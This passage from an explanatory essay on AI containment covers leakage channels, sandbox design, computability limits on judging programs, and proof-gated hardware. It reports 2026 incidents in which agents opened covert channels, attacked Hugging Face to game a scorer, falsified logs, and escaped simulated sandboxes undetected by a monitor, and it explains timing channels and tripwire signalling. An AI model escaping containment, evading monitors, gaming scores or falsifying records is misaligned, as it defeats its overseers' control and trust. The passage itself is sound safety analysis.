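The calculation also assumes that each answer is yes or no and that the answers are the only channel. If "undetermined" is allowed as a third answer, ten answers can form 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences. If the AI can choose which of 1,024 seconds to reply in, and somebody notes the time, each reply carries another ten bits, so ten yes-or-no answers carry 110 bits. If the keepers think of this channel, they can close it by holding every answer until a fixed time, much as Lampson's operating system added delays.

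All this makes the AI less useful. At ten bits a day, the one-megabyte blueprint would take about 2,190 years to arrive. Even a modest relaxation lets a lot more through. Armstrong mentions letting the oracle give a probability to three figures, and a probability to three decimal places carries about as much as ten yes-or-no answers. (He notes that the keepers might then need fewer follow-up questions.)

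Some valuable answers are short, however. The smaller of the two factors that Cole found, 193,707,721, fits into 28 bits, and anybody can check it with a division. Only one answer is correct, so an AI that gives it cannot choose what it sends. But many designs for a medical device would work, and the AI could choose one that passes the keepers' tests and has a flaw that suits it. The trade-off is therefore least severe for questions with a single, checkable answer and most severe for open-ended designs, which are a large part of what anyone would want from a superintelligence.

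### Building the container

Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that AI developers would use, so they gave it a more modest purpose. They agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want it for testing AIs that developers hope to make safe by other means, such as designing them to learn human values, or at least not to resist when people correct their faults. Developers are unlikely to get such a design right the first time, so the container is meant to hold the early attempts.

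Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and were discouraged to find that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. (A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted programs.) The rate of discovery suggested that many more flaws remained. People could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think that the repaired software would withstand something smarter.

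Disconnecting the machine from every network (airgapping) does not solve the whole problem either. The AI could still falsify its test results, interfere with the software monitoring it, or alter the hardware so that part of the AI survives a reset. Such tampering also threatens the hardware that checks proofs on a device. In slides that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has put online, Babcock says a proper container must guarantee that it runs only the code its owners want, only where they want it, that it has no unexpected channels in or out, and that it keeps accurate logs. He adds that vulnerabilities "aren't magic", and that engineers can identify their types and consequences in advance and change a system's architecture instead of patching one hole after another.

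The guidelines recommend several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not let the AI escape. They also recommend tripwires that shut the AI down if it seems to be behaving dangerously. Internal boundaries should stop the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are. A tripwire may also have to withhold the details of what set it off, because an AI could trigger it on purpose to send the staff a message.

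Babcock and colleagues distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Heavy containment is meant to stop the AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate people. They worry that researchers will find a strict container so awkward that they break something essential to get round it. They also cite Schneier's Law, the maxim that anyone can invent a security system they cannot break themselves. A container therefore needs years of attack by independent experts before anyone should trust it, and an escaped AI might not allow a second attempt at containment.

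### What happened to real sandboxes in 2026

Superintelligence did not exist in 2026, but several organisations were trying to confine AI agents skilled enough at hacking to warrant testing. In July, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

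Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they looked for a way to cheat. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The argument from leaks usually features an AI that wants to be free, but these agents seem to have left their box in pursuit of a test score. A box may therefore have to withstand a determined escape attempt even by an AI that has no interest in escape for its own sake.

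The incident also counts against two of the precautions above. Armstrong's plan to compare the answers of several oracles works only if the oracles cannot communicate, but these agents found a covert channel and then achieved things together that none could have managed alone. Babcock's container has to keep accurate logs, but METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

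Other incidents that summer are weaker evidence, although news reports tended to group them with this one. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* notes that these models had not deliberately tried to escape. They had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that one model accepted that it had no connection, saw signs that its target was real, and then decided again that it was in a simulation. A newer model concluded that the target was real and stopped. These incidents are little evidence of whether a superintelligence could break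 out of a sound sandbox, but they do show that a box can fail even if the AI does nothing to break it.

In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the agents were barely contained, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. They went beyond their task and tried, among other things, to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. A test without internet access would have been safer but less realistic, which is again the trade-off between usefulness and leakage. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how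 it designed the tests. By October it could resume most of the work.

In December AISI published a more systematic result. Developers commonly have one AI monitor another by reading the other's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

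In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the figures. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer model, whose maker AISI did not name, reached 32 per cent on the same measure. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

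That last finding is the most encouraging one for people who build boxes. If each extra barrier makes the AI take more steps, and more steps make it easier to detect, then barriers and monitoring reinforce each other. This advantage may shrink as models improve, however. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. If an AI can do more of its planning without writing it down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning has less evidence to work with.

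Traps may also be losing their value sooner than Armstrong expected. They work best on an AI that never considers whether it is being tested, and in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered this in 96 per cent of runs. That does not necessarily mean it has learned to tell a test from real use.

These results are strong evidence against relying on ordinary sandboxes. Agents well short of superintelligence escaped from one that a leading company had meant to keep closed, and newer models evade a monitor more often than older ones. The results are much weaker evidence about a purpose-built box. None of these agents was confined to a bunker and limited to answering ten questions a day. They had software tools, shared services and in some cases the internet, because their work required them, and AISI's highest escape rate came from its weakest simulated sandbox.

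A narrow, purpose-built box would have far fewer openings, and the limit on how much information its answers can carry would still hold. But it would not have been through the years of attacks that Babcock and colleagues think a container needs, and it would be risky to let a superintelligence be the first to test it. Demand is also a problem, because companies mostly want AI to write software, run experiments and design things, and it can't do any of these through a box that allows ten bits a day. If they widen the channel enough to receive a working program, they will again be letting out millions of bits, which somebody will then run on a computer outside the box.

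## The claim that containment is mathematically impossible

Before anyone runs a program that came out of a box, they will want to know whether it is harmful. The argument from computability is that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. It starts from a theorem that Turing proved in the 1930s, whereas the arguments from persuasion and leaks depend partly on guesses about what a superintelligence could do. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about what it implies for boxes.

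### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians failed to settle that conjecture for more than 250 years. Seeing the program stop would settle the question, but watching it run for a year shows only that it didn't stop within that year. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that the same is true of harm, since seeing a program do harm proves that it is unsafe, but seeing it run harmlessly for a while doesn't prove that it will stay harmless.

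The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program will eventually stop. No such procedure exists. Suppose somebody has written one, called Halts. Anyone could then write a program, Contrary, that applies Halts to Contrary's own code, loops forever if Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that Contrary will run forever. (A program can contain a copy of its own code, though arranging this takes some care.) Halts is therefore wrong about Contrary, so it does not solve the halting problem.

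A family of questions is undecidable if, as here, every possible procedure fails to answer at least one of them correctly. The family must be infinite, so a single question cannot be undecidable. For any particular program, the right answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", and a trivial procedure that always prints that answer is correct. People may not know which answer is right, but that doesn't make the question undecidable.

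Turing's proof was about what machines print, not whether they halt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, his well-behaved machines were the ones that go on printing digits forever. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine is one of these, and used the result to show that none can decide whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol. This is close to the modern claim about AI, with harming someone in place of printing the symbol.

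### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Whether a program ever deletes a file is such a property, so no procedure can answer that question for all programs. The theorem does not cover non-semantic properties such as a program's length, which anyone can measure.

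The proof is a reduction, which shows that a solution to a new problem would also solve an old one that has no solution. Suppose a tester can tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether some program T stops on some input I, we could write a new program that receives a number n, runs T on I, ignores the result and then returns n². The new program squares its input if T stops, but returns nothing if T runs forever, so the tester's answer would tell us whether T stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every T and I, the tester cannot exist. The same argument works for almost any behaviour other than squaring.

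### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed vault that blocked all output might prevent harm, but it would not contain the machine in this sense, because it would also block harmless actions.

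Alfonseca and colleagues divide the job between two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then disables R if the answer is TRUE and lets it run if FALSE. Anyone who had Harm could write Control in a few lines, so the difficulty lies in writing Harm. They generously assume that somebody has expressed a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, which would itself be an extraordinary achievement.

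They then define a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, an explicit program that harms humans and takes a finite time.

The first step harms nobody, because T runs in isolation from the outside world. The second step happens only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T stops on I.

Suppose Harm works for every program. Then we can find out whether T stops on I by applying Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Harm returns TRUE if T stops and FALSE if T runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist. The proof is correct, and it is essentially Rice's argument with harm in place of squaring.

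So far, the result is about all programs, most of which are nothing like an AI. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence through their Assumption 2. They reason that because R and the state of the world are both arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and D must include every input that such a machine could receive. They also assume that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

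The assumption does not quite support this conclusion for any particular AI, because an AI that can run any program won't necessarily run it and then do harm if it finishes. An AI might run every program users submitted, yet be incapable of harming anyone whatever the input. Harm(R, D) would then be FALSE for every D, and a procedure that always returned FALSE would always be right, although the AI's owners might have no way of knowing this. The question is undecidable for a particular AI only if its harmful acts can depend on the outcome of arbitrary computations. An AI that obeyed every instruction would meet this condition, since somebody could tell it to run a program and release a virus if the program ever stopped. A hostile AI might meet it too. But this is an assumption about how the AI behaves, and it doesn't follow from the AI's intelligence or the complexity of the world.

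Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that developers could stick to programs that people can verify. They answer that considering restricted classes of programs and inputs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that existing proof methods work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak because people also write easily verified programs in general-purpose languages. The point about the world is stronger, since any proof of safety would need some account of what the AI's outputs do once they leave the computer.

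They also concede that people handle other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, this would leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Even an error rate of one in a trillion might not be enough to contain a superintelligence, because the rate is an average over some collection of programs, and an adversary does not choose programs at random. If the judge wrongly passes one harmful program in a trillion, a superintelligence might find it. But the errors need not be dangerous. A judge (or a gate on a device) that refuses whatever nobody has proved safe can err only by blocking harmless things.

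Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers to show how hard such judgements are in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and leaves the most marks possible for its number of states before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew for certain which five-state machine left the most. The leading candidate, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989, left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but about forty other machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. These machines are vastly simpler than any AI. The general problem remains undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof that a computer checked.

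The Max Planck Society made a bolder claim to the public than the journal article did. Its *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* says the calculations showed that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". In the article, Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of their safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not start a chain of events that launches missiles, yet people are confident that it won't. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is a judgement about AI that the theorem does not settle.

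### Why particular programs can still be verified

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the proof to Rice's theorem and points out that developers need to verify only the program they intend to run, not arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, whatever the theorem implies about programs in general. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

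The Cambridge researchers also reject Assumption 2. They argue that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. The Cambridge researchers reply that people could carry out any program by hand but choose what to do for reasons, and that nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

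This reply is logically correct, and engineers' experience supports it. Automatic tools have proved that some Windows device drivers always finish each task they start, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its specification requires.

The reply is less reassuring about the AIs that companies were building in 2026. AI agents are useful largely because they write and run programs, often before anybody has read them, so developers could not forbid arbitrary subroutines without making the agents much less useful. The possibility of a proof also doesn't help until somebody finds one. Engineers generally write the programs they mean to verify with verification in mind, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The Cambridge researchers acknowledge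 part of this difficulty, saying that complex programs may well have consequences that people fail to foresee and calling this a great potential source of risk.

### Building an AI that always stops

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility theorem. They therefore advise developers to build AI from components proved to have the desired property, combined only by operations that preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary AI and then try to verify it. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

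The main example is halting. A simple neural network always halts because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, somebody could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and judge every output, so whether the network ever gives a bad output is decidable. However, with inputs of only 300 bits, there would be about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases to try.

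Melo and colleagues prefer to filter the outputs. A judge function examines each answer the AI computes, and if it rejects one, the system sends a harmless default answer instead. The AI must halt because the judge function cannot examine an answer that never arrives. An agent might never halt, since it typically calls a model repeatedly until the task seems complete. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, a limit they compare to mortality. The possible final states should be few enough, perhaps about 32, for human specialists to analyse each one.

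The theorem does not rule out the filter, because the filter checks the program's output instead of predicting it. But all the difficulty now lies in writing the judge function, which Melo and colleagues assume already exists. That may be a fair assumption when the output is a yes-or-no answer, but to judge the blueprint of a medical device, the function would have to detect every dangerous flaw that a superintelligence could hide in it. They acknowledge that halting does not make an AI safe, and that a decidable question may still take far too long to answer.

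The claim that halting makes other properties decidable holds only if the inputs have a limited length. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs another program T on an input I for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. This program finishes on every input, but some value of n would make it do harm if and only if T eventually stops on I. There is therefore no general method for deciding whether programs of this kind are safe.

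### Finite computers

One objection to this argument is that real computers have finite memories. A program running undisturbed on a finite machine must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. Watching it for long enough would therefore show which it does.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the most thorough reply to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that the search may take too long to be practical. A machine with a million bits of memory has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. He also argues that no shortcut will always work. For the worst specifications, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem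 a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method solves every case of a problem this hard.

His other objection is that a certificate for one machine does not cover other machines. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. So no algorithm can take an arbitrary safety rule and decide whether it holds on every possible finite computer. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier of general AI can be at once sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time).

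The objection about time rules out exhaustive search, but it is a result about the worst cases, which developers can try to avoid. The objection about other machines matters much less for a boxed AI, because its keepers have only one particular computer to worry about. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that modifies itself might produce a different configuration next. However, a program that rewrites itself within a fixed memory only moves between states of the same finite machine, and the original search covers all of those states. The AI would need more hardware to get beyond them, and unless its keepers had supplied that hardware, it would already have escaped.

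### Self-modification and supervisors of supervisors

A longer part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns AIs that change themselves. He represents self-improvement as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and defines safety as any non-trivial property of what a program computes. He considers rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. For these, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. (It requires that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe. This is odd for a rule against harm, but a similar argument covers the opposite case.)

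He then argues, more strongly, that even if the current version of an AI is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be, so only an AI that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This does not follow from the theorem, and an example in his own paper contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification deletes all its answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one will not be. No algorithm can decide in general whether the current version is safe.

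The stronger conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and each new version responds to input 0 as the old version responded to input 1. The current version might clearly be safe because it answers 0 to input 0, but respond to input 1 by running T on I and then answering 0. The next version is then safe only if T stops. This rule causes trouble because it makes the next version's safety depend on behaviour that nobody has examined. An AI's keepers could forbid such rules, or require a proof before each modification. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, although it reduces the AI's ability to improve itself.

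Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on would always leave the last supervisor uncertified. A supervisor weaker than the AI it watches will have blind spots, and one strong enough to have none must also be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor.

That is a fair warning against trusting an AI merely because another AI vouches for it. But the theorem assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself in a way that can make it unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervisors must be able to carry out any computation, but gives no reason why they must modify themselves, and their owners could prevent this. Some kinds of checking also don't require a supervisor as capable as the AI. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm Cole's factors.

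He also proves a limit on testing. Suppose a verifier checks a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage, and accepts the program if it behaves well on all of them. There is a sequence of programs that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others, so the verifier accepts them all. An AI that can recognise tests might behave like this on purpose. But the theorem applies only to verifiers that judge a program by its outputs. Someone who reads the code can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if a program doubles whole numbers, a one-line proof shows without any testing that it never returns an odd number.

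Gumbau Mezquita's theorems establish that for any such verifier, some program will defeat it. But he writes that whether a particular AI ever does so is an empirical question.

### A judge that may decline to answer

Turing's theorem applies to a judge that must answer in every case, so a natural way around it is to let the judge admit ignorance. Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved that this approach also has limits. Their 2025 paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, showed that under strict definitions of all three terms, no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The 2026 revision, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms are better because the old ones suggested a much broader result.

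Under their definitions, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People trust it if they assume it is accurate, for whatever reason. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem is that no system can have all three properties.

The proof resembles Turing's. Let A be an AI that judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that applies A to the program's own code. If A answers that the program stops, it loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. If A answered "stops", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer. The program therefore does stop, which means that "runs forever" would be wrong as well, and A can only answer "don't know". But people who trust A can follow the reasoning in this paragraph,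 and so they have a short proof that the program stops. (This version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices. The full proof needs neither assumption.)

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to judging whether programs are harmful, provided that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. Setting a deadline does not help much. For any number of steps, there is a program that people can easily prove will not stop within that many steps, but A must either run for almost as long or answer "don't know". They also consider systems that give probabilities and need only be right to within 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always declines to judge it.

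The theorem shows less about human superiority than it may seem to. People can solve the problem because they assume that A is accurate, and a second AI could solve it just as easily by making the same assumption. Humans have the same kind of limitation. If Alice never says anything false, she can never assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that human reasoning is superior in general. Developers could add the missing answer to A, but somebody could then construct a new program that the resulting system could not solve.

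An accurate judge will sometimes fail to clear a harmless program, but this drawback looks small to the people running the box, because the programs in the proof are contrived and have little use. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call the AI in this self-referential way may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Even then, the accurate judge would never clear a harmful program, which is the error the people running the box most need to avoid.

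### What the theorem implies for boxes

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether to let it out of a box. Despite its title, the paper does not show that an AI would get out. Alfonseca and colleagues start by supposing, as a best case, that people have contained the AI perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to release it. The proof also relies on isolation, at the step where HaltHarm runs T without hurting anybody.

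The theorem therefore concerns the decision to open the box, not the strength of its walls. Armstrong's concrete bunker does not depend on predicting what the program inside will do, because its walls are the same for every program. The limit of ten yes-or-no answers also holds even if nobody can predict which answers the AI will give.

The theorem rules out a perfect universal judge of programs, a single procedure that always finishes, stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one through. A plan to widen a box's output channel and have such a judge inspect whatever comes out therefore cannot work. The planners could instead accept that they will sometimes reject harmless programs, or require the AI to write its programs in a form that people can verify. A well-built box might still hold an AI whose behaviour nobody could predict, and even a solution to the halting problem would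 not fix flaws in how a box was built.

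## The proposal to make dangerous devices demand proofs

Containment offers no protection against an AI that nobody tries to contain. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who runs an organisation called Beneficial AI Research, had this problem in mind when they made their proposal in 2023. Meta had recently given academic researchers access to a powerful language model, and somebody leaked it within a week. An anonymous hacker had altered another freely available model and given it the goal of destroying humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that people with bad intentions could run such models on any hardware they could get.

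The proposal assumes that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. An AI can plan an epidemic, but somebody or something still has to make the virus. Defenders could therefore guard the equipment without having to prevent the planning. The safeguards would have to withstand an adversary cleverer than their designers, and Omohundro sees only two absolute guarantees against such an adversary, mathematical proof and the laws of physics. Devices should therefore be built so that they physically cannot act without a proof of safety.

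The premise fits viruses and missiles better than persuasion, which needs no machinery. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proof that a human is behind each social media account. This would hinder large groups of bots, but not an AI persuading someone in a private conversation.

### The components

The plan builds on proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee devised to protect operating systems. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to use it to guarantee much more, and they divided the work into four jobs: discovering how to do a task, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 AI was already better than people at discovering how to do many tasks, such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and considered writing the code and proving it correct the really hard jobs.

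Provably compliant hardware is their name for a chip or machine that can run only code with a valid proof. The hardware's restrictions would be like laws of nature for the software, which would have no way to disobey them. People, by contrast, can break a legal contract, and they usually obey it because a court might punish them.

Such hardware enforces a rule called a provable contract. The name comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out financial transactions automatically. In the November 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro explains that a smart contract must specify what to do in every situation. A provable contract only states constraints, and anyone may propose an action along with a proof that it satisfies them. The contract for a delivery drone, for example, would not need to list every permitted route.

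A provable meta-contract restricts how people can create or change other contracts. It might set out a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level meta-contract might contain basic human values, which would be far harder to write down than a voting procedure. Suppose a DNA synthesiser's contract includes a list of permitted sequences. A meta-contract could let a biosafety board add a sequence if five of its seven members signed the change, and the hardware would check the signatures. An AI that wanted to add a sequence would have to forge five signatures or win over five members.

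Some useful contracts would not have to define harm. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest AI programs that stop working after a certain date, or that run only in certain places. They also describe chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens that expire quickly. If it stopped issuing them, every AI that depended on them would shut down. The chip would only have to check that its token was valid, which is much easier than checking that a program is safe. The scheme fails if an AI learns to forge tokens.

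Tegmark and Omohundro compare the system to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug. Society would still agree on the standards for AI, but the hardware would enforce them automatically.

### One command, from request to action

Suppose an AI working for a courier wants a drone to deliver a parcel. Its request is a flight plan, a list of points that the drone will visit in order, flying straight from each to the next. People have already written the specification, which requires the drone to stay inside a certain square kilometre and never rise above 120 metres. The drone's engineers have established that it never strays more than 5 metres from its planned line.

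The AI has to send a proof along with the plan. If two successive points have heights *a* and *b*, every point on the line between them has height (1 − *t*)*a* + *tb* for some *t* between 0 and 1, which is never more than the larger of *a* and *b*. So if no point on the list is higher than 115 metres, the planned line never rises above 115 metres and the drone never rises above 120. Similar reasoning applies to the four sides of the square. The proof is a few lines long, although it covers infinitely many positions.

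The proof checker goes through these lines, mostly comparing numbers. If every step is valid, the gate sends the plan to the motors. It must send exactly the plan that the proof describes, because the proof guarantees nothing about any other plan.

Now suppose one point is at 117 metres. Adding the 5 metres gives 122, so the proof fails. The AI could include a line stating that 122 is less than 120, but the checker would reject it however intelligent the AI was. The gate blocks the command, and the motors do not start. The drone might have kept to 117 metres, in which case the gate has prevented a harmless flight. The AI can lower the point to 115 metres and try again.

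The gate does not have to assess the AI's motives, but it depends on the engineers' figure of 5 metres, which comes from measurements and a model of the drone. Whether such models can be good enough is a separate question from whether the proof is valid.

Long proofs could be slow to check. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that an operating system could remember which programs it has already checked. Omohundro's essay also describes cryptographic methods that compress a long proof into a very short certificate and can hide the prover's trade secrets. These methods would suit a small device, but most of them rest on cryptographic assumptions, so they share the weakness of digital signatures.

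### Where the terrorists' plan would stop

In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, terrorists want to spread an AI-designed virus by drone. The synthesiser and the drones would require safety proofs, but the terrorists would face other checks first. The design software would not produce a design without a proof that the design is safe for humans. The chips in data centres would not run an AI program that lacked a safety certificate, and chip factories would not sell chips without the necessary checks.

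One working gate would stop this plan, because the terrorists would need every stage to succeed. But they could change the plan, for instance by not using drones, so the drone's gate would protect people less than a gate on a machine that has no substitute.

The gates would also require very different proofs. Nobody knows how to prove that a newly designed molecule is safe for humans. Omohundro has since explained that a biosafety board would decide which sequences were safe, and a synthesiser's gate would only check that the order was on the board's list. This makes the proof almost trivial and the gate much more feasible. But a scientist with a new sequence would have to wait for the board, and safety would depend on the board judging sequences correctly.

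The gate on AI chips is the most ambitious, because it would restrict the AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro envisaged people deploying only AI that consisted of proof-carrying code. They did not expect neural networks to qualify, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. Developers would instead use neural networks to discover algorithms and other knowledge, then have AI rewrite what the networks had learned as ordinary code that a computer can verify.

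This plan has a gap. Developers have to train each neural network before anyone can extract what it has learned, and training means running an unverified network on powerful chips. The chips would have to make an exception for training, and the developers would presumably still want a box to confine the network while it ran.

Omohundro's 2025 essay relies less on verifying the AI. It places the provable contract between the AI and the software, machines or networks that the AI acts on. The AI can then be an inscrutable neural network owned by a stranger, as long as it can supply proofs. This version fits today's AI much better and contrasts most clearly with confining an AI in a box.

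### How a gate differs from a box

Boxing an AI requires knowing which AI to confine and keeping every copy of it inside. A thousand copies on separate computers would need a thousand boxes, but one gate on a given synthesiser would apply to all of them. Omohundro notes that people have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, so it is far too late to box those.

A gate also works on anonymous commands, because it accepts a valid proof from anyone. Omohundro argues that liability law, by contrast, will fail for very capable AIs because they will be able to hide where they came from, and a victim cannot sue an unknown culprit. He says that people could even use results from an untrusted AI on untrusted hardware in an untrusted country, as long as the hardware checking the proofs was secure.

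Another difference is that a box becomes safer as its output channel narrows, while a gate can safely receive a proof of many millions of bits, because the checker only accepts or rejects it. This requires a checker written well enough that a malicious proof cannot make it do anything else. The AI can therefore send a complicated design through a gate, but not through the strictest kind of box.

A gate also needs no human gatekeeper to approve each action. Many proposals for regulating AI would keep "humans in the loop" to approve what it does. Omohundro considers this ineffective and possibly dangerous, because people think too slowly to control a complex AI and because the AI could manipulate them. He wants people to choose the rules in advance instead. This would protect against the kind of persuasion in Yudkowsky's games, but not against pressure on the people who choose the rules.

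However, a box that works has the advantage of also preventing harms its builders never thought of, because the AI cannot reach anything outside it. A gate blocks only what its rule forbids, and only on its own machine.

### First targets and coarse rules

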